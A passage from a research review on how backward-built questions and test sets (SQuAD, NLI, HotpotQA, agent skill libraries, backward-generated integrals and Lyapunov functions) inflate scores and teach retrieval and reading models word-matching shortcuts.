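| SQuAD | 33.2% | 20.2% | 68.8% | 63.2% |

The learned retrievers did better than BM25 on the first three datasets, whose questions came from people who didn't know the answer, but worse on SQuAD, whose question writers had the paragraph in front of them. Someone who tested only on SQuAD would have chosen BM25, which was the worse choice for real searches.

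The TriviaQA results are less clear. TriviaQA's question writers knew the answers, and Lee and colleagues took BM25's small lead on the dataset as a sign that such questions suit word matching. But DPR beat BM25 there by 12.5 percentage points, so the writers' knowledge of the answers may have given BM25 only a slight advantage, which a better dense retriever could overcome. On SQuAD, DPR still scored below BM25.

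SQuAD's narrow range of articles may also help explain BM25's lead on it. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that borrowed wording gave BM25 "a clear advantage", but they also note that SQuAD's questions cover only about 500 Wikipedia articles, a very narrow training set for a learned retriever. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a lot. On training questions they had set aside, which were probably about many of the same articles as the rest, BM25 led ORQA by only 28.1% to 26.5%. On the separate test questions, its lead grew to 13 points. Much of that lead may therefore reflect how poorly ORQA coped with unfamiliar articles.

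Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, provide better evidence that wording matters. They trained a dense retriever to imitate BM25, using random Wikipedia sentences as queries and treating the ten passages BM25 ranked highest for each as correct. They then combined it with an ordinary dense retriever. The combination found an answer in the top 20 passages for 83.0% of questions in Natural Questions, compared with 79.5% for a standard DPR model. For SQuAD, the figures were 73.0% and 52.0%. The gain was probably larger on SQuAD because its questions share more words with their passages. SQuAD's narrow choice of articles can't easily explain the difference, since the BM25 imitation hadn't trained on SQuAD questions.

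The experiment also shows that dense retrievers can learn to rely on shared words. Lee and colleagues had found something similar before they trained ORQA on questions. They first used random Wikipedia sentences as queries, and the retriever had to find the text surrounding each one. They usually deleted the sentence from that text. When they always left it in, so that every query was an exact copy of part of its passage, ORQA's accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 6 points, to almost the same level as BM25's. When they always deleted it, accuracy fell by nearly 10 points, because the retriever never learned how useful matching words can be. A dense retriever trained on questions that borrow heavily from the wording of their passages might therefore behave a lot like keyword search.

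These retrievers are old and small by current standards, so the sizes of the gaps are mainly of historical interest. The underlying problem still comes up when developers test agents' search tools.

### A skill library with two sets of queries

An agent may have access to hundreds of "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks, and has to find the right one before using it. Kolluru and Sportsman (2026), in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, tested two ways of searching a library of 690 skills, BM25 alone and a hybrid of BM25 and a dense retriever. Both searched only each skill's name and one-line description, and a search counted as successful if the right skill was among the top five results.

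They first used 37 queries that one of the system's builders had written while reading the library. They then used 117 queries from another team, which had deliberately avoided echoing the descriptions and added an automatic test to reject any query that echoed them.

| Ranker | 37 author-written queries | 117 non-echoing queries |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 94.6% | 50.4% |
| Hybrid | 94.6% | 73.5% |

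The two rankers appeared equally good and close to perfect on the author-written queries. On the other set, the hybrid was 23 points better but still failed about a quarter of the time. Kolluru and Sportsman stress that only the queries changed between the two tests. They attribute the difference to queries that repeat wording from the descriptions, which makes a BM25 search more like looking something up by its exact name.

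The queries changed in several ways, though. Different people wrote them, and the second team was probably also trying to make them hard. Some of that team's queries were "indirect", meaning they described a symptom without naming the skill needed to deal with it. These would be difficult even for a ranker that ignored wording. Kolluru and Sportsman didn't measure how many words the queries shared with the descriptions, and they didn't test the same request with and without the description's wording.

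The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The 94.6% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 37 queries, but its 95% interval runs from about 82% to 99%. That interval is well above the keyword ranker's 50.4% and just above the hybrid's range of roughly 65% to 82% on the second set.

The published figures also allow a partial check on difficulty. The success rates for indirect queries, 41.9% for keyword search and 62.8% for the hybrid, imply that there were 43 of them. On the other 74 queries, keyword search succeeded 41 times (55%) and the hybrid 59 times (80%). Both rates are far below 94.6%, so the indirect queries account for only a small part of the drop. The other queries could still be harder than the author-written ones for other reasons, such as covering skills that are easily confused.

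Keyword search, which relies entirely on words, lost 44 points, while the hybrid lost only 21. This is another clue that echoing mattered, because the two should have fallen by similar amounts if the second set had simply been harder for both equally. But the 23-point difference isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of wording. Both rankers were already near the maximum on the first set, so the hybrid might have had an advantage that didn't show on such easy queries.

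The second set may also understate success on ordinary requests, because real users sometimes know a skill's name or happen to use the same words as its description, and the automatic test removed such queries. The success rate on ordinary requests might fall between the two sets of results. The study provides good evidence that author-written queries can badly overstate how well a search tool works, but it doesn't establish that borrowed wording accounts for all 44 points, or even most of them.

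### When language models write the test queries

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied 82 queries for testing search systems. People wrote 51 of them, GPT-4 wrote 18, and an older model, T5, wrote 13. Both people and GPT-4 had judged which passages were relevant, which let the researchers examine the effects of machine-written queries and machine judgments separately.

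Search systems of all types tended to score higher on the machine-written queries. Scores were measured in NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant results near the top. In a statistical model that accounted for query length, estimated difficulty and other factors, a query from GPT-4 raised scores by 0.059 when people judged the results. Having GPT-4 judge the results raised scores by 0.207. Some of the inflation blamed on machine-written queries may therefore come from lenient machine judges.

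The order of the systems changed less than their scores did. Rankings from the synthetic tests correlated moderately to highly with those from the fully human test, although systems built on GPT models tended to benefit from GPT-4's queries and judgments. The Cranfield results were probably similar, with scores that were too high but a comparison that was roughly right. The evidence is fairly thin because it comes from only 31 machine-written queries from one collection. Rahmani and colleagues also didn't measure how much wording the queries shared with the relevant passages, so the machine-written queries might have been easier because they were clearer or more complete.

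A more direct check is to run BM25 on the finished queries. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) describes a dataset of machine-written questions about Wikipedia articles. The dataset's developers filtered out copied phrases and then had the questions paraphrased. To test whether this had worked, they counted how often BM25 ranked a correct passage first. It did so somewhat more often than on QASPER, a set of human-written questions where its success rate was only 22.7%. The rate was still low, which the developers regard as proof that the questions are worded very differently from their sources.

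This test is useful and takes little compute, but a low success rate can understate how much shared wording helps an agent. A question might repeat distinctive words that occur throughout an article. BM25 could then rank the wrong passage from the right article first, which would count as a failure even though an agent that can open the whole article could easily find the answer.

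## What did question-answering models learn from such questions?

Before search agents, much question-answering research was about readers. A reader is a model that receives a question and a passage and has to find the answer in that passage, so it never runs a search. From about 2017, researchers ran experiments to find out how readers, and similar models that compare two sentences, were scoring so highly. They found that many of the models relied on shortcuts. These models were tiny by current standards, so the early results need checking against newer ones.

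### Guessing the label from half the example

An early result comes from natural language inference, a task closely related to question answering. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Developers built the main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, backward from the labels by showing crowd workers a premise and having them write one hypothesis to fit each label. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are there, the neutral one is that she is supporting her family, and the contradiction is that she isn't taking money for the sticks.

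Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, though without the premise it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

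The classifier could do this because the workers' word choices differed by label. They often wrote contradictions with words such as "nobody" and "no", or said that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the premises described photos of dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this. Their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and "outdoors" became one of the words most typical of entailment. Workers also seem to have made some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

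To see whether full models used the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied on the clues, although the hard examples could be harder for other reasons. The model still got most of the hard examples right, so it had learned more than the workers' habits.

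Language models now write much of this kind of data, and they leave similar clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a test with BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. After training only on the human-written hypotheses in SNLI, BERT correctly predicted 72% of SNLI's labels and 88% of the labels for hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contained some of the same clues as the crowd workers' hypotheses, and contained them more consistently.

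Developers have also tried to collect data without such clues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses over three rounds, trying to fool a model. Models given only the hypothesis did poorly on this dataset. But in the second and third rounds, RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, scored about 43% with both sentences and about 42% with the hypothesis alone. The dataset's developers conclude that the questions were too hard for the models of the time. A good result therefore requires both a low score from a partial-input model and a clearly higher score from a full-input model.

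Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. Filters for search-agent tasks could have the same problem, since removing the questions that one shortcut solves may leave a different pattern behind.

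### Matching words instead of meaning

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether SQuAD models could tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely resembles it. One question asks which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the passage says Prague. Their test adds a sentence such as "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" to the end of the passage. The right answer doesn't change, because the new sentence is about a different person and year.

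A program produced these sentences by changing names, numbers and other important words in the question, inventing an answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and rejected sentences that made the answer ambiguous. Jia and Liang measured performance in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. The average F1 across 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In an analysis of four of these models, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

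The drop to 36.4 somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Jia and Liang tried up to five versions of each sentence on a model and counted the most damaging one. When they added one version at random, the 16 models averaged about 47. Adding a random version lowered people's scores only from 92.6 to 89.2.

The models were harder to fool when a question reused wording from the passage. For one of the best models, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the questions it started to get wrong. A close match in the original passage apparently made the model less likely to rely on the added sentence.

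Word matching can't explain all the fragility, though. Jia and Liang also added strings of ten common English words. They chose the words by trial and error to confuse each model, but didn't deliberately include words from the question. The average score for four models still fell from 75.7 to 46.1.

Retraining one model on passages with added sentences raised its score on the original attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the model scored only 39.2. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar fake answers.

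McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested word matching more cleanly. They suspected that inference models answered "entailment" whenever all of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise. This rule usually works on MultiNLI, where 2,158 training examples support it and 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn to treat those as exceptions and otherwise keep the rule.

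McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote templates for simple sentence pairs on which the rule fails. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer called the judge." BERT got 0% of these swapped pairs right, although random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored about 98% on pairs where the rule gives the right answer. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so their mistakes didn't come from the same rule.

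BERT's errors probably came more from its training data than from its design. It could distinguish subjects from objects in grammar tests, but training on MultiNLI had done little to make it use that ability. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built from the same templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set, BERT did very well on the new test and no worse on ordinary MultiNLI questions.

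However, adding counterexamples to the training data sometimes replaced one simple rule with another. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences that don't imply the hypothesis but none that do. BERT then got 0% of the passive sentences that do imply it right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis. Counterexamples can discourage a shortcut, but they need to be varied enough that no new shortcut fits them.

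### Questions with fewer steps than intended

Some shortcuts come from a question's structure. The dataset HotpotQA consists mostly of "multi-hop" questions, which crowd workers wrote to require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from the other that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. In the standard version of the task, the model receives these two paragraphs along with eight others meant to distract it.

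Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that considers each paragraph separately, so it can't combine information from several. It gives the answer from whichever paragraph looks most promising. It still reached 67.1 F1, while the best systems at the time scored just under 70. In the bonobo example, only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can ignore the reserve.

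People could take these shortcuts too. Min and colleagues removed one of the two necessary paragraphs and gave 200 questions to graduate students, who scored 82.1 F1. Another group that saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. Min and colleagues then examined 100 of the questions to find out why one paragraph was often enough:

- 27% did need both paragraphs.
- 35% had weak distractions. For example, only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held a government position.
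- 26% contained more clues than necessary. One asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that the founder was an American industrialist and the father of modern shipbuilding, but the company's name is enough.
- 8% had never needed more than one step.

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Min and colleagues also cut each question to the five words starting with its question word. The single-paragraph reader still scored 52.1 F1, so the type of answer requested and a few nearby words were often enough to find the answer.

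More misleading distractor paragraphs seemed to help at first. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that the model was likely to mistake for the right paragraph, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on similar examples, the model recovered to 60.1, even though it still couldn't combine paragraphs.

The problem persists in tasks that language models write for search agents, as the first drafts from Xu and colleagues' SAGE pipeline showed. Unlike Min and colleagues' reader, a modern agent can combine documents, but it may not need to do so to answer such questions.

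### Changing the share of shortcut questions

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) changed how common shortcuts were in the training data while keeping the topics, vocabulary and number of questions about the same, unlike the studies above. They started from SQuAD and made two versions of each example, one that a shortcut could solve and one that required recognizing a paraphrase.

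In one dataset, the shortcut was to match the type of answer. For example, a passage says that Martin Luther received a master's degree in 1506, and the question asks when he graduated. In the shortcut version, 1506 is the only date. The challenging version also says that he entered university in 1501, so the reader has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". In the other dataset, the shortcut was to match words. The shortcut version included both a sentence that repeated most of the question's wording and a paraphrase of it, while the challenging version included only the paraphrase. Lai and colleagues created the paraphrases by translating sentences from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They rejected any pair in which the answering sentence still contained more than a quarter of the question's words, not counting very common ones.

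They then trained BERT and an older model, BiDAF, on mixtures in which 0% to 90% of the questions had shortcuts. On the answer-type dataset, BiDAF scored 69 F1 on challenging questions when no training question had a shortcut, and 55 when 90% did. Both models showed the same trend on both datasets. Performance on shortcut questions changed much less, so an ordinary test set full of shortcuts could have hidden most of the decline.

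Shortcuts were also easier to learn. When BERT trained only on shortcut questions from the answer-type dataset, it took 250 steps to reach 90 F1 on its training data, compared with 350 steps on the challenging versions. When Lai and colleagues limited how much of BERT's final layer could affect its answers, it needed 96 units to reach 91 F1 on the shortcut questions and 384 on the challenging ones. They argue that the model learns the easy rule first, and if that rule solves 90% of the questions, the remaining errors do little to make it learn anything harder.

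This is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. The answer-type dataset had 6,306 training questions, so when 90% were shortcuts, only about 630 were challenging. BiDAF might have done just as badly after training on those 630 alone. Testing whether the shortcut questions themselves prevented learning would require keeping the number of challenging questions fixed and adding shortcut questions. The result matters either way to a developer with a limited number of tasks, because every shortcut task takes the place of one that could have taught something harder.

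### Training on machine-written questions

Shinoda and colleagues examined question generators that borrowed even more wording from the passage than SQuAD's human writers did, which should make this problem worse. To test this, they trained two sizes of BERT on SQuAD alone, and then on SQuAD plus the output of each of four generators. They divided the evaluation questions by the share of their words that appeared in the passage, with 30% as the cutoff.

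Shinoda and colleagues report that the extra questions often hurt performance on low-overlap questions while improving it on high-overlap ones. The full results are more mixed. The four generators, two sizes of BERT and two sets of evaluation questions give 16 comparisons with SQuAD-only training. The table shows how often the share of exactly correct answers fell or rose.

| Model | Low-overlap questions | High-overlap questions |
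|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Fell in 4 of 8, rose in 4 | Fell in 2 of 8, rose in 6 |
| BERT-large | Fell in 5 of 8, rose in 3 | Fell in all 8 |

The expected pattern appears only in the smaller model, and only weakly. The larger model got worse on high-overlap questions every time, so the generated questions may have been too poor to help it. Two of the generators wrote questions with similar amounts of overlap for the same passages and answers, but one set was clearly more useful than the other for BERT-base, so something besides overlap affected the results.

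Many of the differences are also too small to mean much. Shinoda and colleagues' averages imply that only about 500 questions in one evaluation set (roughly 5%) and about 800 in the other had low overlap. Differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

They also tried the opposite approach, using synonyms to replace words that SQuAD questions shared with their passages. This reduced the overlap but produced some clumsy phrases ("How many text file remain classified?"). Adding 70,000 of these questions to the training data raised BERT-base's accuracy on low-overlap test questions from 70.9% to 73.6% and barely changed its accuracy on the rest. BERT-large gained only half a point on low-overlap questions and lost 1.4 points on high-overlap ones. This is some evidence that training on questions with less overlap helps a small model answer low-overlap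 questions, but also that the benefit could shrink as models improve.

### Larger models and longer training

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) give the strongest evidence against treating word matching as a permanent weakness. They trained models of different sizes on MultiNLI and tested them on the word-overlap part of McCoy and colleagues' test. The table shows accuracy after one and six passes through the training data.

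| Model | Passes | Overlap rule gives right answer | Overlap rule gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% |

MultiNLI's training data naturally contains a few counterexamples, fewer than one in a thousand examples, and these were enough for RoBERTa-large to learn when the rule fails. Ordinary test scores barely showed this kind of improvement. With longer training, RoBERTa-base improved by 67 points on the examples where the rule fails but by only 1.2 points on MultiNLI's standard validation set.

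Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap as the gap between the last two columns, which can be misleading. BERT-base's gap shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5, but mostly because it got much worse on the examples where the rule works. Its average accuracy across both columns stayed close to 50%, the same as guessing. BERT-base had stopped following the rule without learning the task, whereas RoBERTa-large did learn it.

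Progress was slower on recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing. Bandel and colleagues also trained models for this task, then tested them on pairs with nearly identical words, such as whether a bad person can become good and whether a good person can become bad. The best model got 93.7% right when the two questions meant the same thing and 42.0% when they didn't.

In the test closest to backward-built tasks, models had to decide whether a passage contained the answer to a question. Crowd workers had rewritten the questions to share more words with the passage. After six passes through the training data, the large version of ELECTRA was right 91.1% of the time when the passage contained the answer and 72.3% when it didn't. The smaller version scored 90.5% and 54.6%. The larger model was clearly better at recognizing when the answer was missing, but training beyond the first pass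 made little difference.

These results seem to conflict with Lai and colleagues' account, in which a model learns the shortcut early and then little in training pushes it to learn anything else. But Lai and colleagues used small models and a few thousand questions, and a larger model can apparently learn more from rare exceptions. It still needs some exceptions, and a training set in which the shortcut always works has none.

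### NoLiMa and newer models

Current chatbots are far larger than RoBERTa and don't need training on a particular dataset before answering questions about a passage, but they can still find information more easily when it shares words with the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text. In many earlier tests of this kind, the question repeated words from the hidden sentence, but in NoLiMa the two have almost no words in common. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

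In short texts of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly, so it had the necessary knowledge. At 32,000 tokens, it scored 69.7%. Ten of the 12 models in the original study scored less than half as well at that length as they had on short texts.

Modarressi and colleagues also ran a control with questions that repeated the hidden sentence's wording. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 98.5% on these questions, 56.2% on questions that required one association, and 25.9% on those that required two. The model could find the sentence almost every time when the words matched, so length alone wasn't the problem. Questions with associations require an extra step of thought, but they caused little trouble in short texts. Scores fell further when an irrelevant sentence contained a word from the question, a variation that resembles Jia and Liang's attack.

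Later models have improved. According to Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* code repository, GPT-4.1 scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and 64.7% at 128,000. The repository also has results for a subset of the ten hardest question-sentence pairs, including results for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering:

| Model | Short texts | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 38.5% |
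| o1 | 99.9% | 31.1% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 58.6% |

Reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote out its reasoning, its score on the hard subset rose from 55.5% to 73.0% at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% at 32,000. A model can reason that the opera house is in Dresden only after it has found the sentence. All these results date from July 2025 or earlier, and the best models have improved a great deal since, so they probably do better now.

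Small models still have serious trouble, which matters because developers build many open search agents on them. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa scores for two open Qwen models. As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering task, the same models fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% and from 85.2% to 75.4%. Changing how the model processes word positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%, so some of the weakness can be fixed without a larger model. At 32,000 tokens, the same change raised the score to only 29.1%.

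NoLiMa doesn't show that backward-built questions caused this weakness. A preference for matching words could come from ordinary text, where two passages that share a word are often about the same thing.

### How agents differ from readers

A search agent has to read each page it opens, so it could make the same mistakes as the models above. It could overlook a relevant sentence because the sentence uses unfamiliar words, or trust a page because it repeats the question's wording. The NoLiMa results suggest that these mistakes are most likely with long pages and small models.

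But an agent also writes queries, which none of these experiments tested. In McCoy and colleagues' test, following the overlap rule produces a wrong answer, whereas an agent that copies a rare name into a search box only gets a list of results, and searching for the name may well have been sensible. Evidence that reading models match words is therefore a reason to check whether agents copy too much from the question, but it doesn't show how often they do.

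Agents can also try again, whereas a reader gives only one answer, so a bad habit directly lowers its score. If an agent's first query repeats the question and finds nothing useful, the agent can reword the query and still reach the right answer. The habit would then cause wasted searches, which would not be visible in a study of final answers alone. An agent can also check a suspicious page against another source, though it may not.

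The number of documents also matters. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph reader fell from 67.1 to 38.4 F1 when it was given paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia. Picking out the only animal works among ten paragraphs but not when thousands of paragraphs are about animals. But much of the drop came from poor retrieval. The reader scored 39.1 with 500 retrieved paragraphs, and 53.1 when the two paragraphs each question was written from were added. The search had missed the paragraph about bonobos because the question doesn't contain that word. An agent could search for the reserve, learn about the bonobos and then search for them, as the question's writer intended.

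Adding paragraphs to the collection doesn't remove every shortcut. The name "Kaiser Ventures" still identifies the founder, much as the smartphone clue could give away *The Emoji Movie*.

Agents might also learn different cues because their training differs. The question-answering models learned from a correct answer to each question, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any sequence of searches that ends in one. Lai and colleagues' approach could still work for agents. Researchers could write two versions of each task with the same facts, one solvable by a shortcut and one not, and train agents on different mixtures of the two. They would need to record the agents' queries as well as their answers, because an agent that tries a shortcut may still reach the correct answer by continuing to search.

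## Does building problems backward skew training even when no wording is shared?

Choosing the answer first affects which problems end up in a training set and what their answers look like, even if nobody copies any words. This effect is hard to study with written questions because those written backward usually also borrow wording. Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a computer can generate the same kind of problem in either direction and check every answer.

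### Integrals built in both directions

Integration reverses differentiation. The derivative of x² is 2x, so an integral of 2x is x². Simple rules give the derivative of any ordinary function, but integration is much harder. Some functions, such as exp(x²), have no integral that can be written using ordinary functions.

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used this difference to generate training data. To build a problem backward, their program generated a random function and differentiated it. The derivative became the problem, and the original function became the answer. To build a problem forward, the program generated a random function and tried to integrate it with SymPy, a mathematics program, discarding the function if SymPy failed. A third method used integration by parts to derive new integrals from known ones without a solver.

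They trained the same small neural network on different combinations of this data. The table shows how often at least one of the network's 50 best guesses was right.

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by-parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

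A developer who tested the backward-trained model only on new backward problems would have thought it had almost mastered integration. The full mixture's 94.3% is less surprising than it looks, because its training set included 20 million forward problems. The 56.1% is better evidence that variety helps, since that model was trained on no forward problems.

Which of two systems scores higher can depend on whether the test problems were generated forward or backward. SymPy solved only about 30% of the backward problems, far fewer than the backward-trained model. On the forward problems, SymPy scored 100% because it had supplied all the answers, while the model scored 27.5%. The forward problems exclude everything SymPy can't solve, and the backward problems overrepresent functions with short integrals.

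Lample and Charton attribute the failures of the model trained only on backward problems to its having learned that integration makes expressions shorter, which is usually wrong for forward problems. Differentiating a long function usually makes it longer still, so backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers only 21. Forward problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The backward model's training data may also have included too few examples of certain functions. The integral of x³ sin(x) contains 15 operators, so a random function generator will almost never produce it, and x³ sin(x) will rarely appear as a training problem. Lample and Charton report that the backward model failed on simple functions of this type.

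Integration doesn't completely rule out copying, either. One of their backward problems is

[x tan(eˣ/x) + (x − 1)eˣ/cos²(eˣ/x)] ÷ x

and its answer is x tan(eˣ/x), which is the first term in the brackets. The rules of differentiation often leave pieces of the original function intact, so a backward-trained model could have learned to look for the answer inside the problem.

### Making the answer harder to read

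Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, tried to prevent this kind of copying. They studied dynamical systems, which are sets of equations that describe how quantities change over time. A system is stable if it stays close to a resting point whenever it starts close enough. In 1892, Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that a system ẋ = f(x) with a resting point at 0 is stable if there is a function V with these properties:

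- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- V(x) grows without limit far from the resting point.
- ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0, which means that V never increases as the system moves. ∇V, the gradient, lists how fast V changes in each direction.

V behaves a bit like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, where the ball can't climb higher than it started. Mathematicians have no general method for finding such functions.

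To build a problem backward, a program chooses V and then constructs a system f that fits it. The simplest choice is f = −∇V, but then a model could recover V just by integrating f, which is much easier. Alfarano and colleagues therefore multiplied each component of −∇V by a random function that is never negative. They then added random vectors perpendicular to ∇V, which don't affect whether V increases, and simplified the result.

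Even this could leak the answer. A standard way of calculating perpendicular vectors leaves the length of ∇V throughout the equations, and a model could learn to recover V from it. Alfarano and colleagues chose the vectors so that this factor never appears. They compare the problem to finding the roots of a polynomial, the values that make it zero. The roots 3, 5 and 7 are easy to see in 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7), but not in the multiplied-out version.

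Alfarano and colleagues trained a model on a million backward systems. It solved almost 100% of new backward systems, but only 73% of a set of forward systems, for which a conventional solver had found the Lyapunov functions. They argue that a model that had only learned to reverse the generator would have scored close to zero on the forward set. This is reasonable, but the gap between the two scores suggests that the backward data were still skewed after this effort to hide the answer.

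### Adding a few hundred forward problems

The same model did worse on a second forward test, where it had to find barrier functions. These are a relaxed version of Lyapunov functions that may equal zero away from the resting point. Alfarano and colleagues then added small numbers of forward problems to the million backward ones.

| Forward problems added | Lyapunov test | Barrier test |
|---|---|---|
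| None | 73% | 35% |
| 30 barrier problems | 75% | 61% |
| 300 barrier problems | 83% | 89% |
| 3,000 barrier problems | 85% | 93% |
| 100 Lyapunov problems | 82% | 29% |
| 1,000 Lyapunov problems | 83% | 37% |

Adding 300 barrier problems, 0.03% of the training set, raised accuracy on the barrier test from 35% to 89%. So few examples could hardly have taught the task from scratch. The model probably had most of the skill already, and the new examples changed the form of answer it tended to produce.

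Backward construction probably caused less of the problem than the 54-point gain suggests. The backward data contained only Lyapunov functions, so the model also learned from the added barrier problems that a weaker kind of answer was acceptable. The Lyapunov test is fairer because the task stays the same, and the gain on it was about 10 points. Adding Lyapunov problems hardly helped on the barrier test, which suggests that added examples need to resemble the problems the developer cares about.

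This suggests the skew may be practical to correct. The conventional solver is too slow and limited to replace a million backward problems, but it can easily supply 300. If search agents behave similarly, a developer might need only a modest number of questions written by people who didn't know the answers, but that would have to be tested separately.

The model's own solutions could also correct some of the skew. Alfarano and colleagues ran the model on random systems, checked its solutions and continued training on 1,000 of the correct ones. Its success rate on new random systems rose from 11.7% to 13.5% on the smaller systems and from 9.6% to 11.9% on a set that included larger ones. Using 5,000 solutions brought no further gain, and the model's score on the forward Lyapunov test fell from 84% to 72%.

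Mixing helped less in a later study by a different group. In *FISolver*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find first integrals, quantities that stay constant as a system changes, such as the energy of a frictionless spring. Replacing or supplementing 2% of their backward data with about 7,000 forward problems raised accuracy on a forward test from 28.4% to 35.4%. The gain was probably smaller partly because they had already used about 2,000 forward answers to train the program that invented answers for their backward problems, so some of the correction happened before the mixing. The forward answers were also very long, often with dozens of operators.

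A varied training set doesn't guarantee that a model learns general rules, either. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested the version of Lample and Charton's model that had trained on all three kinds of integration problem. It could integrate 26x⁴² but not 88x⁴², and it could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not their sum. For 20.7% of simple functions of the form k₁ cos(k₂x), all of its ten best guesses were wrong. These failures may have nothing to do with backward construction, but they show that the model had large gaps despite scoring high on all three generators' test sets.

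### Is some skew unavoidable?

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, argue that for very hard problems, no fast generator can produce representative training data. Their proof is about yes-or-no problems. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and to coNP if every "no" has one. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. The argument has four steps:

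1. Suppose a fast program uses random numbers to generate problems with correct yes-or-no labels.
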